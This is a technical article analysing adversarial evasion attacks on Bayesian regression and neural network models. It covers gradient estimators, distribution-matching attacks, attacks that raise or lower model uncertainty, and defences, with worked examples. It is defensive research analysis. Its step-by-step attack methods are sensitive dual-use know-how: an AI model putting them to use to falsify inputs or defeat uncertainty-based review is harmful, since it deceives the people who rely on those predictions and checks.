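For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shortens the change x′ − x to length ε and keeps its direction.

Suppose that μ_n = (−1, 2), x = (0.5, 0), the target is 3 and η is 0.05, and ignore sampling noise. The prediction starts at −0.5 and the gradient is 2(−0.5 − 3)(−1, 2) = (7, −14). The first step moves the input to (0.15, 0.7) and the prediction to 1.25. The second moves the input to (−0.025, 1.05) and the prediction to 2.125. Each step halves the remaining distance, and the input approaches (−0.2, 1.4), where the prediction is 3. If the ℓ2 budget is 1, the projection stops the search at about (0.05, 0.89), where the prediction is 1.74. With a step size above 0.2, each step would overshoot by more than the last, until the projection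 limited the input.

Each iteration uses N + M posterior samples, which takes a lot of computation if the attacker has to run a sampler for every one. But the posterior stays the same throughout an evasion attack, so the attacker can draw a large set of parameter values once and pick from it at random. Only the outcomes y depend on x′ and need fresh draws.

Arce and colleagues tested the estimator on a regression where they could also compute the gradient exactly. Histograms of the estimates were centred on the exact values, as they should be for an unbiased estimator.

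### The exact attack on a linear regression

When the predictive mean is x′·μ_n, the attacker can find the best change without any search. Let r = x′ − x be the change and α = G* − x·μ_n the shift the attacker wants. The problem is to bring r·μ_n as close to α as the budget allows. Under an ℓ2 limit, the most efficient direction is that of μ_n itself, so if the target is within reach the solution is

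r = α μ_n/‖μ_n‖₂²

The attacker can reach the target if |α| ≤ ε‖μ_n‖₂. Otherwise, the best change has length ε and points in the direction of μ_n, or in the opposite direction if α is negative.

For other norms, the largest possible shift is ε times what mathematicians call the dual norm of the coefficients. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use the same fact to show that an attacker can increase the absolute error of a linear prediction by exactly that amount. For μ_n = (−1, 2), a current prediction of −0.5 and a target of 3, α is 3.5:

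| Limit on the change | Largest shift | Budget needed | Change r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (Euclidean length) | ε‖μ_n‖₂ = 2.24ε | 1.57 | (−0.7, 1.4) |
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | ε‖μ_n‖₁ = 3ε | 1.17 | (−1.17, 1.17) |
| ℓ1 (sum of absolute changes) | ε‖μ_n‖∞ = 2ε | 1.75 | (0, 1.75) |

These changes are large, since the covariates are standard normal and a typical input is only about 1.4 from the origin. With only two coordinates, the attacker can't add up many small changes as they could across the pixels of an image.

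Arce and colleagues report much smaller budgets for this example. They say that an ℓ2 change of about 0.2 raises the mean from −0.5 to 1.9, and that about 0.3 is enough to reach 3. But by their formula, a budget of 0.2 can move the mean by at most 0.45, and a budget of 0.3 by at most 0.67. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because with 700 training points μ_n should be within about 0.1 of (−1, 2). The two reported figures are consistent with each other, since both imply a coefficient vector with a length of about 12. The experiment may therefore have used different coefficients or a different scale from those the paper describes. The formula is still correct, and the figures in the table follow from it.

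The spread of the posterior over β has no effect on this attack, so the predictions of two models with the same μ_n are equally easy to move. As Arce and colleagues note, with a prior centred on zero and equal precision for all coefficients, μ_n is also the estimate from ridge regression, a standard non-Bayesian method. The same change to the input would therefore shift the ridge and Bayesian predictions equally. Averaging over the posterior makes a difference only when the model or g is nonlinear.

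Random errors in x are far less harmful than an attack of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any weight vector. Measurement errors with zero mean therefore leave a linear prediction unchanged on average, while an attacker aligns every part of the change with the coefficients.

### Results on three datasets

Arce and colleagues next attacked linear regressions on three public datasets: 4,898 white wines with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score, 768 buildings with 8 features and a heating load, and 20,640 Californian districts with 8 features and a median house value. These models also estimate the noise variance, but their predictive mean is still x·μ_n. The target was twice the average outcome in the training data. The table gives the root mean squared distance between the predicted mean and this target,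 followed by the root mean squared error against the true outcomes:

| Dataset | Measure | No attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Distance to target | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Wine | Prediction error | 0.90 | 2.04 | 4.75 |
| Energy | Distance to target | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| Energy | Prediction error | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.90 |
| Housing | Distance to target | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |
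| Housing | Prediction error | 0.80 | 2.31 | 2.37 |

These results fit the closed form well, unlike those from the synthetic example. For wine, the distance falls by 1.87 at a budget of 0.2 and by 4.55 at 0.5, or a little over 9 per unit of budget. For energy, the rate is about 5 at both budgets. A linear model should behave this way, because the largest shift is ε‖μ_n‖₂ for every input. On the housing data, most predictions have nearly reached the target at 0.2, so the extra budget hardly increases the prediction error.

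The housing model is not necessarily the most fragile. Per unit of budget, the wine predictions moved about as far as the housing predictions, but their target was more than twice as far away. The effect of a given budget also depends on the features' units. Recording a feature in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its values by 1,000 and divides its coefficient by 1,000, so a budget of 0.5 allows a much smaller change to the feature.

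The wine target is also unrealistic. The initial distance of 5.94 implies an average quality of about 5.9, so the target is close to 12, while the scores in the data run from 3 to 8. At a budget of 0.5, the typical prediction is above 10. The experiment shows how far an attacker can push the model, but a simple check for impossible outputs would catch such predictions. A subtler attacker would choose a lower target, which would also require a smaller change to the input.

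### The winery

Another experiment uses the wine data with a nonlinear g and a Bayesian neural network (BNN). A winery measures the true indicators x of a wine but declares slightly different indicators x′ to a rating agency. The agency's model predicts the quality y, and the value of a bottle is

g(x,y) = exp(y²/100) − c(x)

where c(x) is the cost of production. The exponential makes each additional point of quality worth more than the last. With the true indicators the expected value is about 1.4, and the winery wants the agency to arrive at 3.

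The network has one hidden layer of three neurons, with 40 weights and biases in total. Arce and colleagues sampled its posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). For such a small network, the samples should approximate the true posterior closely, so a successful attack is probably not the result of a poor approximation. However, networks in practical use are far larger.

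Algorithm 1 reached the target of 3 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. As in the regression on the same data, the target is higher than any real wine could justify. Leaving out the cost, a bottle of quality 5.8 is worth 1.4, the best quality in the data, 8, is worth 1.9, and a value of 3 requires a quality of about 10.5. (The cost seems to matter little here, since the first term alone gives 1.4 for an average wine, and the paper omits c(x) when it returns to this experiment later.)

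Because g is convex in y, greater uncertainty about quality also raises the expected value, but the effect is small. At a mean quality of 6, increasing the predictive variance from 1 to 4 raises the expected value from 1.46 to 1.54. Most of the rise to 3 must therefore come from a higher predicted quality, unless the attack made the predictive distribution extremely wide.

### The single-step baseline

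Arce and colleagues found no existing attack as general as theirs, so they built a baseline from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The baseline estimates the gradient of J once and moves every covariate by ε in the direction that reduces J. In the winery case, it needed a larger ε than Algorithm 1 to reach the target, and its results were less stable.

The baseline, as described, exceeds the budget that limits Algorithm 1. Changing each of p covariates by ±ε gives a Euclidean length of ε√p, which is 1.41ε for the two covariates of the synthetic example and 3.32ε for the 11 wine indicators. With ε = 0.5, the baseline would move a wine's indicators a distance of 1.66, while Algorithm 1 would move them at most 0.5.

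The published results leave some doubt about whether the code took a full ±ε step in each coordinate. On the synthetic data, the baseline did about as well as the exact ℓ2 attack up to ε = 0.3. With coefficients in the ratio −1 to 2, a full step should move the mean 34% further than the exact attack. A step shortened to ℓ2 length ε would move it 95% as far as the exact attack, which fits the reported result better. The code may therefore have projected the baseline back into the ℓ2 ball, though the paper doesn't mention this.

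In the winery case, Algorithm 1 does better than the FGSM baseline whether or not the baseline was shortened. The comparison was fair if it was shortened, and otherwise FGSM did worse despite making a much larger change. But part of FGSM's disadvantage comes from the task. It always takes a full step, which suits an attacker who wants the largest error but overshoots a specific target once ε is large enough. It also changes every covariate by the same amount, including those whose estimated gradient is mostly noise. A stronger baseline would try several step lengths along the same direction and keep the best one.

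### Which features to protect

To see how the norm affects the attack, Arce and colleagues attacked one wine under an ℓ1 limit and an ℓ2 limit, both with ε = 0.3. Their table labels the results as perturbed indicators, but the numbers are changes to the indicators, since their norms come to exactly 0.3. The following figures come from that table:

| | ℓ1 limit | ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators changed | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
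| Change to the eighth indicator | +0.176 | +0.226 |
| Change to the fourth indicator | −0.081 | −0.133 |
| Largest other change | 0.017 | 0.073 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Euclidean length | 0.20 | 0.30 |

An ℓ1 limit caps the total amount of change, so the attacker does best by concentrating it where each unit has the most effect. In a linear model, that is the single feature with the largest coefficient. Here the network is nonlinear and the attack uses sampled gradients, so the change extends to six indicators, but two of them account for 86% of it. Under an ℓ2 limit, many small changes use little of the allowance, so the attacker changes every indicator roughly in proportion to its influence. The same ε also allows a much larger total change under ℓ2, so the two attacks are not equally strong.

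Both attacks concentrate on the eighth and fourth indicators, and Arce and colleagues suggest protecting such influential features first. They did not test this defence, but we can roughly estimate its effect from the ℓ2 changes. If the network were linear near this wine, those changes would be proportional to its coefficients. Fixing the two indicators at their true values would then leave an ℓ2 attacker with about 49% of the original shift, and an ℓ1 attacker with about 32%. Protecting a few features therefore works better against an attacker who can falsify only a few measurements than against one who can adjust all of them slightly.

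In the two-covariate regression, the benefit of securing a feature depends heavily on which one the defender chooses. Securing the second covariate, whose coefficient is 2, reduces the largest shift an ℓ2 attacker can cause from 2.24ε to ε. Securing the first reduces it only to 2ε and has no effect against an ℓ1 attacker, who would not have changed that covariate.

Limits on plausible values could also help. The attacks lower this wine's fourth indicator from 0.006 to −0.075 and −0.127. All the original indicators are between 0 and 0.5, which suggests that the data were scaled so that 0 is the lowest value. If so, both altered wines have a measurement that is impossible or at least lower than any in the data, although the paper describes the declared indicators as "indistinguishable in routine checks". An attacker can add such limits to the projection step of Algorithm 1, but the fourth indicator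 would then contribute almost nothing to this attack.

The ranking of features comes from one wine and one choice of g. In a linear model, the same feature has the most influence on the predictive mean for every input, but in a neural network the most influential feature can change between inputs, so a defender would have to repeat the analysis on many inputs before deciding which features to secure. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) later proposed a different defence, which treats the attacker's change as uncertain and averages over the forms it might take.

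## Attacks that reshape the whole predictive distribution

An attack on the predictive mean leaves the rest of the distribution to chance. This matters if the victim also looks at the spread. For example, a rating agency may treat a high score with a wide range differently from the same score with a narrow one. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* had already attacked networks that output distributions, but it targeted the expected value of one statistic at a time. In the second attack of Arce and colleagues, the attacker specifies a full target distribution π_A(y) and solves

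minimise KL(π_A(y) ‖ π(y|x′,D)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Part of this divergence is the entropy of the target, which does not depend on x′. The attacker can drop it and minimise

L(x′) = −E[log π(y|x′,D)], with y drawn from π_A

The attacker draws outcomes from the target distribution and changes the input until the model assigns those outcomes high probability. If the target puts all its probability on one class, L is the model's negative log probability for that class, which is the loss that gradient attacks on classifiers already use.

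### A ratio of two averages

Since the predictive density is a posterior average, the derivative of its logarithm is a ratio of two averages:

∇L(x′) = −E[ E_γ[∇π(y|x′,γ)] / E_γ[π(y|x′,γ)] ]

The outer expectation is over y from the target, and both inner ones are over γ from the posterior.

The obvious estimate averages the numerator and the denominator over M posterior draws, then divides the first average by the second. This ratio is biased even though each average is unbiased. For example, if the estimated denominator is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, its mean is 0.2, whose reciprocal is 5, but the mean of the two reciprocals is about 6.7. In the point attack, using separate samples for the two factors removed the bias because the gradient was a product, but it doesn't remove the bias of a ratio.

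With few draws, the bias can reverse the attack. In the linear regression with noise variance 1 and little epistemic uncertainty, an attacker who wants the same mean but four times the variance should add epistemic variance, because L falls by 1.5 for each unit added. The plain estimate of this slope with M draws averages −1.5 + 2/M. With one draw the average is +0.5, so the attacker would move the input to where the model is more certain. Two draws give the right sign but a third of the right size, and 64 draws give −1.47.

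Goda, Hironaka and colleagues encountered the same kind of ratio when searching for the most informative experiment to run, in *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (2020). They show that under certain conditions the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M, and warn that a small M can lead the search to a poor solution. Their remedy is multilevel Monte Carlo, which Arce and colleagues adapt.

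### The multilevel correction

The idea is to write the exact gradient as a rough estimate plus an endless series of corrections, and then to compute only one randomly chosen term. For a single estimate, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw an outcome y from the target distribution.
2. Pick a level ℓ = 0, 1, 2, … at random, with probability ω_ℓ proportional to 2^(−τℓ).
3. Draw M_ℓ = M₀·2^ℓ parameter values from the posterior and compute the ratio from all of them.
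4. If ℓ is above 0, split the draws into two halves, compute the ratio from each half, and subtract the average of these two ratios from the full one.
5. Divide the result by ω_ℓ.

Algorithm 2, the published attack, repeats steps 2 to 5 a total of R times for the same y and averages the results. It then moves x′ and projects it back into the budget, as Algorithm 1 does.

The halves in step 4 are the same size as the full sample one level down, so each correction has the average value "estimate at this level minus estimate at the level below". When we add up all levels, everything cancels except the limit, which is the exact gradient. Dividing by ω_ℓ compensates for how rarely the attacker picks each level. In the regression example with M₀ = 1 and τ = 1.5, the average values are:

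| Level | Posterior draws | Plain estimate | Correction | Probability | Correction ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 64.6% | +0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 22.9% | −4.4 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.00 | −0.50 | 8.1% | −6.2 |
| 3 | 8 | −1.25 | −0.25 | 2.9% | −8.8 |

The full series 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … sums to the exact value, −1.5. Almost two thirds of the individual estimates come from level 0 and have the wrong sign on average, but the rarer levels outweigh them.

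Subtracting the ratio computed from only one half of the draws would be simpler and give the same average, but Goda and colleagues argue that the mean square of this correction falls no faster than the number of draws rises. Rare levels then need either too many draws or too large a multiplier, so no choice of probabilities keeps both the expected computation and the variance finite. Using both halves cancels most of the noise. If the ratio were a linear function of its two averages, the full ratio would equal the mean of the two half-sample ratios and the correction would be zero, so only the effect of curvature remains. The mean square then falls like 2^(−βℓ) with β up to 2, and any τ between 1 and β works.

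The proof assumes that the gradient of the log-likelihood is bounded, which is false for normal noise, but the method can still work when this assumption fails. Goda and colleagues measured β at about 1.64 in a test with lognormal outcomes, and Arce and colleagues found that their estimates were centred on the exact gradient in the synthetic regression.

The expected number of posterior samples per step is

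R · M₀ · (1 − 2^(−τ)) / (1 − 2^(−(τ−1)))

This is about 2.2·R·M₀ at τ = 1.5, the value in that lognormal test. It falls from 4.4·R·M₀ at τ = 1.2 to 1.6·R·M₀ at τ = 1.9, but a higher τ makes the rare multipliers larger. Arce and colleagues chose τ by trial to balance these two effects.

Some steps need far more draws than average. At τ = 1.5, about one pick in 33,000 lands on level 10 or above and needs at least 1,024·M₀ draws. The variance of the number of draws is infinite for every τ below 2. *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* (2024) includes a truncated version with a little bias. If the attacker stops at level 10, the remaining bias equals that of a plain estimate with 1,024·M₀ draws.

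All this assumes independent draws from the posterior. *Randomized multilevel Monte Carlo for embarrassingly parallel inference* (2021) notes that posterior inference usually gives biased estimates of the corrections, and it adds a second layer of randomisation to remove the bias. An attacker who picks from a stored pool of draws gets an unbiased gradient for the pool's predictive distribution, which is close to the true one if the pool is large and the sampler worked well. For a small model, the attacker could average over the whole pool at every step and ignore the tiny bias. The multilevel method is worthwhile when each draw requires a computationally intensive pass through a network.

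### How far an input can raise the variance

Even with an exact gradient, some targets are out of reach. In the regression with known noise, the attacker can raise only the epistemic term, xᵀΛ_n⁻¹x, and has to bring it to about 3 to quadruple a variance that starts near σ² = 1. With independent covariates, Λ_n is roughly n+1 times the identity matrix, so the altered input needs a length of about √(3(n+1)):

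| Training rows | Covariates | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Independent | 5.7 |
| 700 | Independent | 46 |
| 700 | Strongly correlated | 17, in the best direction |

A typical input has a length of about 1.4, so Arce and colleagues say such attacks are unlikely to work on their large synthetic sample, and they switch to ten training rows. They start from x = (0.43, 0.33), with a target that has the same mean and four times the variance, and report that an attack with a budget of 1 could not fully reach it. By the formula, a budget of 2 would not be enough either, because it could raise the variance only from 1.03 to about 1.6, and the target is 4.1. With 700 rows, the same budget would raise the variance by less than 1%.

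Holding the mean fixed is the easier part of this task. With two covariates, the attacker can move the input perpendicular to μ_n, which increases the epistemic term without changing the predictive mean. This direction would not exist with a single covariate.

Correlated covariates make the attack easier, as the last row of the table shows. Arce and colleagues generated 1,000 points with a correlation of about 0.98 (the covariance matrix they print implies 0.99). These points lie close to a line, so they contain little information about what happens away from it. The variance of the covariates in the thinnest direction is 0.134, compared with 1 for independent covariates. The model's predictions are therefore much less certain in that direction, and the required length drops from 46 to 17.

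The published example starts at (0.35, 0.35) with a budget of 2. The variance increased, whereas the same budget had no effect with uncorrelated covariates. The mean also shifted, and most test points moved parallel to the true coefficients. Arce and colleagues suggest that the higher variance may compensate for the shift. This is hard to believe because the formula allows a variance increase of about 5% at this budget, and along the true coefficients the displaced mean adds about 200 times as much divergence as the extra variance removes. Either the experiment differed from its description or the search had not converged. The formula still supports the general point about correlation.

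Arce and colleagues suggest reducing collinearity as one defence. An easier one may be to replace Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations of the training inputs in the input's direction. When n is large, xᵀΛ_n⁻¹x is approximately the squared Mahalanobis distance of x divided by n. With 700 rows, quadrupling the predictive variance therefore requires an input about 46 standard deviations out, whether or not the covariates are correlated. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, an input with 180 centimetres and 60 inches is a small change in Euclidean distance but an obvious error to anyone who knows that the two columns should agree.

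### Results on three datasets

Arce and colleagues ran the distribution attack on the same wine, energy and housing regressions as before. The target was a normal distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. The first three columns of figures show their average divergence from the target. The last is an estimate of what the point attack would have achieved, based on the distance it left to its own, very similar target, with the variance unchanged:

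| Dataset | No attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | Point attack at ε = 0.5 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 | 1.9 |
| Energy | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 | 11.5 |
| Housing | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.8 |

Most of the fall in divergence probably comes from the change in the mean, although Arce and colleagues take it as evidence that the attack can manipulate predictive uncertainty. If a prediction has the target mean and a quarter of the target variance, the closed-form divergence is 0.81, which is almost exactly what the housing attack reaches at a budget of 0.2. The divergence between the altered and original housing predictions at that budget also fits this explanation. It is 2.85, and shifting the mean alone would make it about 3.2.

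For the wine data, an attacker who corrected the mean and left the variance alone would reduce the initial 20.02 to about 0.8. The attacker also has little prospect of correcting the variance, because with several thousand training rows, quadrupling it takes an input about 100 standard deviations from the average wine.

The last column suggests that Algorithm 2 did not find the best attack on wine or energy. The estimate is rough, because one attack's target is twice the average outcome and the other's is twice each prediction's mean, but this difference is too small to explain a gap between 1.9 and 8.4. The objective is not convex, so a search can stop at a local minimum, and the large multipliers in the multilevel estimate make the steps noisy. An attacker who wants a distribution with a much higher mean might do better by running the point attack first and then refining its result.

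The rise from 0.82 to 0.89 on the housing data also reflects the search, because every input allowed at 0.2 is still allowed at 0.5, so the best attack cannot get worse. The difference is also well within the reported margins of about 0.25. More surprisingly, the altered predictions at 0.5 are on average 11.35 from the original predictions, although the target is only 4.00 away. The attack must have gone well past the target for at least some districts.

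### A wine that looks excellent

The distribution attack on the winery's Bayesian neural network (BNN) has the same kind of target, a distribution with double the mean and four times the variance of the prediction for one wine. Arce and colleagues report that an attack with a budget of 0.7 produced a large rise in the mean and a notable rise in the variance. The probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 rose from nearly zero to over 0.9.

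The noise variance in this network does not depend on the input, so the extra spread must be epistemic. A nonlinear network can produce this spread more easily than a linear regression. Different posterior draws fit the training data about equally well but bend in different directions outside it, and a change of 0.7 is enough to move the input outside that data. The wine discussed earlier has no indicator above 0.5.

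The jump in probability, however, comes from the higher mean. For a normal distribution to put 90% of its mass above 7.5, its mean must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above 7.5. With a standard deviation of 0.9, about the size of the error in the linear regression, the mean must be close to 8.7, which is above the best score in the data. At that mean, extra variance makes the attack less effective, so doubling the standard deviation lowers the probability from 0.91 to 0.75.

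This experiment shows that an attacker can make a prediction both much higher and more uncertain. A winery might find that useful, since a wide range makes an implausible score look less like a precise error. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker can falsify a model's confidence while leaving its forecast plausible.

### What the attacker needs to know

So far the attacker has known the model and its posterior. Arce and colleagues also tried four gray-box attacks on the wine network, in which the attacker builds a substitute model from partial knowledge, computes the altered indicators on it and submits them to the real one. They ran each attack four times from slightly different starting points. For the point attack, the table gives the distance between the value the attacker achieved and the target of 3, which starts at about 1.6:

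| What the attacker has | Point attack, distance at ε = 0.5 | Distribution attack |
|---|---|---|
| All the data, wrong architecture | About the same as with full knowledge | Little loss |
| The 7 most predictive of 11 features | 0.43 | Little loss, better than full knowledge at small budgets |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 | Little loss |
| The 7 least predictive features | 1.36 | Divergence of 19.63, clearly worse |

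Architecture matters least, presumably because two networks that fit the same data well must learn that the same indicators raise quality. Having less data weakens the attack more, and the attacker with a third of the data moves the predictive distribution a little over halfway to the target.

The two feature-limited attacks differ because a few indicators have most of the influence. By the same linear estimate as for protecting features, an ℓ2 attacker who could change only the seven most influential indicators would keep 98% of the original shift, and one limited to the seven least influential would keep 37%. The actual attacks covered about 73% and 15% of the distance. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the substitute model, whose estimates for the available features also include effects of the missing ones. Arce and colleagues describe even the weakest attack as reasonably effective,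 which seems too generous because it reduced the distance only from 1.6 to 1.36.

An attacker with full knowledge could copy any gray-box attack, so partial knowledge can't be an advantage. Yet at small budgets, the attack limited to the seven best features beat the one with full knowledge, which is another sign that Algorithm 2 often fails to find the best attack.

### Averaging over candidate models

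An attacker who doesn't know the model can also treat it as one more uncertain quantity. Arce and colleagues propose a list of candidate models 𝓜₁, …, 𝓜_K with prior probabilities π₁, …, π_K and the averaged prediction

π(y|x′,D) = Σᵢ πᵢ ∫ π(y|x′,γᵢ) π(γᵢ|𝓜ᵢ,D) dγᵢ

Both algorithms stay the same except that each posterior draw begins with a random choice of model. If the attacker can see some of the real model's outputs, the attacker can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model. Arce and colleagues report no experiments on this.

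Averaging predictions over plausible models should suit attacks on the mean, because a change that raises the average prediction is likely to raise the victim's prediction too. It could mislead an attacker who wants to raise the variance. Suppose the attacker wants a variance of 4 and has two equally likely candidate models, each with a predictive variance of 1. The attacker finds an input at which one model's mean is 1.73 above the target mean and the other's is 1.73 below it. The averaged prediction has a variance of 4, but the victim uses only one of the models, so its variance is still 1 and its mean is 1.73 away from the target.

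### Why variance attacks transfer badly

In a last gray-box test, Arce and colleagues returned to the synthetic regression and gave the attacker a different dataset from the same source and a prior with half the variance. Attacks on the mean worked about as well as with full knowledge up to a budget of 0.3, but clearly less well at larger budgets. They found no budget at which attacks that aimed to quadruple the variance while keeping the mean succeeded.

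In attacks on the mean, a small budget is too small to reach the target, so both attackers use all of it, moving the input in nearly the same direction. With a larger budget, the informed attacker stops exactly at the target, while the other stops where the substitute model predicts the target value.

The variance attack fails partly because it needs long moves. The attacker chooses a direction that leaves the mean unchanged under the substitute coefficients, but the victim's coefficients are slightly different. If the attacker and victim each have n rows of data, the difference in any one direction is typically about √(2/n) when the noise variance is 1. The move that quadruples the variance has a length of about √(3n), so the victim's mean typically shifts by √(2/n) × √(3n) = √6, or about 2.4. This shift doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, because more data makes the attacker's coefficients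 more accurate but requires a proportionally longer move. On average, the attack reduces the divergence from the target only from 0.81 to about 0.75, while an attacker with the right coefficients could reduce it to zero.

The distribution attacks on the wine data transferred much better because they aimed mostly to raise the predicted mean, which an attacker can do knowing only roughly which indicators matter. Arce and colleagues conclude from the synthetic test that keeping the model and data secret can weaken attacks, though they consider secrecy a partial solution. On this evidence, secrecy protects a linear regression's reported uncertainty fairly well but its point forecast much less.

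## Attacks that make a model falsely certain or falsely uncertain

Systems that use a Bayesian model often act on its uncertainty. They may refuse to answer, pass the case to a person, or filter out inputs unlike the training data. An attacker who can manipulate the uncertainty can therefore change what the system does without changing any predicted label.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attack. An underconfidence attack raises the model's uncertainty and threatens the availability of the system. For example, a doctor may use the uncertainty of a computer-drawn tumour outline to decide which scans need a closer look, and an attacker who raises it creates unnecessary work. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty and threatens the system's integrity. Police officers may disregard a crowd count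 with a wide interval, which poor lighting might cause, but an attacker who narrows the interval could lead them to trust a count that is far too low.

An uncertainty estimate has no true value to compare it with, so it's less obvious what counts as a successful attack. Uncertain predictions should be wrong more often than certain ones, and Ledda and colleagues count an attack as successful if it breaks this relation. Lowering the uncertainty of a correct answer does little harm by itself. An attack is dangerous when it makes the model confident about wrong answers or unfamiliar inputs, or uncertain about ordinary inputs.

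Depending on the rejection rule, an attack that makes unfamiliar inputs look certain can also cause ordinary inputs to be rejected. With a fixed threshold τ, the system accepts the attacker's inputs, but other people's inputs are unaffected. If the system instead sends the most uncertain 10% of cases to a person, that person reviews an ordinary input in place of each unfamiliar one that escapes review.

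### Digits and letters

Arce and colleagues tested both harms on a BNN that classifies MNIST digits. The network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each and about 8,000 weights and biases. They fitted its posterior by variational inference. Their unfamiliar inputs came from notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J in the same format. Without an attack, predictive entropy was generally low for digits and higher for letters, so a threshold could separate most of them.

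Arce and colleagues used both the point attack (Algorithm 1) and the distribution attack (Algorithm 2) to raise the entropy of digits by pushing the probability of every class towards one tenth. They used the distribution attack to lower the entropy of letters by pushing all the probability onto one class. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attack on digits raised their entropy so much that Arce and colleagues call the network nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but at the same budget this attack also nearly removed the entropy gap between letters and digits.

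This is a small budget for an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels alters each by 0.018. The standard ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows a change about 17 times as large.

Arce and colleagues then simulated selective prediction on an equal mix of digits and letters, keeping only the images with the lowest entropy. A digit classifier is wrong about every letter, so accuracy depends on filtering the letters out. Before the attack, accuracy was high when the system kept only the images it was most certain about, because most of these were digits. The attack sharply lowered accuracy whatever share of the images the system kept. When the system keeps every image, their ranking doesn't affect accuracy, so any drop in that case must come from changes in the predicted labels. This is plausible because an attack that aims for equal probabilities can also push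 a digit into another class.

The distribution attack did better than the point attack on digits, and about equally well on letters. Arce and colleagues don't explain this, but the gradients suggest a reason. If one posterior draw gives a digit's class a probability of 99.9% and splits the rest evenly, the slope of the point attack's squared distance with respect to that class's score (the network's output before conversion to a probability) is about 0.002, while the slope of the distribution attack's KL divergence is about 0.9. Probabilities near 0 or 1 change very little when the scores change slightly, so the point attack takes very short steps. A letter might start at 50%, where the slopes towards full certainty are 0.28 for the point attack and 0.5 for the distribution attack, so the choice of objective matters much less.

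The point attack also works on a deep ensemble with very little modification if the attacker treats the separately trained networks as posterior draws. Arce and colleagues tested this but show the results only in a graph and don't say how the ensemble compares with the BNN. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 attack by Zeng and others that had already kept deep ensembles from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

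### Why entropy may be easier to raise than to lower

In the linear regression with plenty of data, the attacker could hardly change the predictive variance. Classifiers are easier to attack because their aleatoric uncertainty depends on the input. For example, in a logistic regression where the log-odds of class A are x·β and the posterior for β is concentrated near (−1, 2), the input x = (0, 2) has log-odds of 4, so the probability of A is 98% and the entropy is 0.13 bits. The nearest input with even odds, where the entropy is 1 bit, is about 1.8 away. More training data would not change that distance much.

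This doesn't explain why raising entropy is easier than lowering it, since moving a prediction from even odds to 98% takes as large a change as moving it from 98% to even odds. One possible explanation is that uncertainty can arise in more ways than certainty, though neither Arce nor Feng and their colleagues test this. An averaged prediction is certain only if nearly all the posterior draws predict the same class with high confidence. It becomes uncertain if the draws predict different classes, or if they predict the same class but each with low confidence. With two classes, if nine draws in ten put all their probability on one class and the tenth puts all of its probability on the other, the entropy is still 0.47 bits.

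The posterior draws also tend to respond similarly to changes near the training data, so one change to a digit can make most of them less certain. On a letter they extrapolate differently, so a change that makes one draw more certain may make another less certain. If this explanation is right, false confidence should be harder to create when the draws are more diverse.

### Clothing among the digits

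Feng and colleagues tested each classifier on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images were FashionMNIST clothing for a classifier of MNIST digits, MNIST digits for a classifier of FashionMNIST clothing, and SVHN house numbers for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. They used FGSM and 40 steps of PGD to lower the predictive entropy of these images. This kind of test is called semantic shift detection, because the unfamiliar images have a different subject from the training images.

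Feng and colleagues measure average selective accuracy. The system rejects the most uncertain images at rates from 0% to 99%, in steps of 1%, and they average its accuracy on the remaining images over these rates. Every unfamiliar image counts as an error. For a test set of half ordinary and half unfamiliar images, they report that a perfect detector scores 87.5% and that the worst system, which rejects all the ordinary images first, scores 12.5%. Random rejection scores 50%.

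The first two figures assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as the system rejects the first half of the images. But if a perfect detector rejects 25 unfamiliar images out of 100, the classifier is right about 50 of the remaining 75, or 67% rather than 75%. For a classifier that makes no mistakes on ordinary images, the limits are closer to 84.4% and 15.6%. The results fit these limits well:

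| Ordinary images | Inference method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 83.9% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9% | 55.2% | 20.0% |
| MNIST | Variational inference on weights | 83.9% | 48.2% | 18.0% |
| MNIST | Variational inference on functions | 84.1% | 60.0% | 15.5% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 77.6% | 61.9% | 45.1% |
| FashionMNIST | The three approximate methods | 75–77% | 29–47% | 15–21% |
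| CIFAR-10 | The three approximate methods | 78–81% | 73–78% | 15% |

Without an attack, all four methods separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. PGD brought the approximate methods close to the worst possible score, so the networks were more certain about most of the altered clothing than about the digits. On CIFAR-10, FGSM had little effect while PGD made detection fail completely, so a defender who tested only against FGSM would have judged the detection robust.

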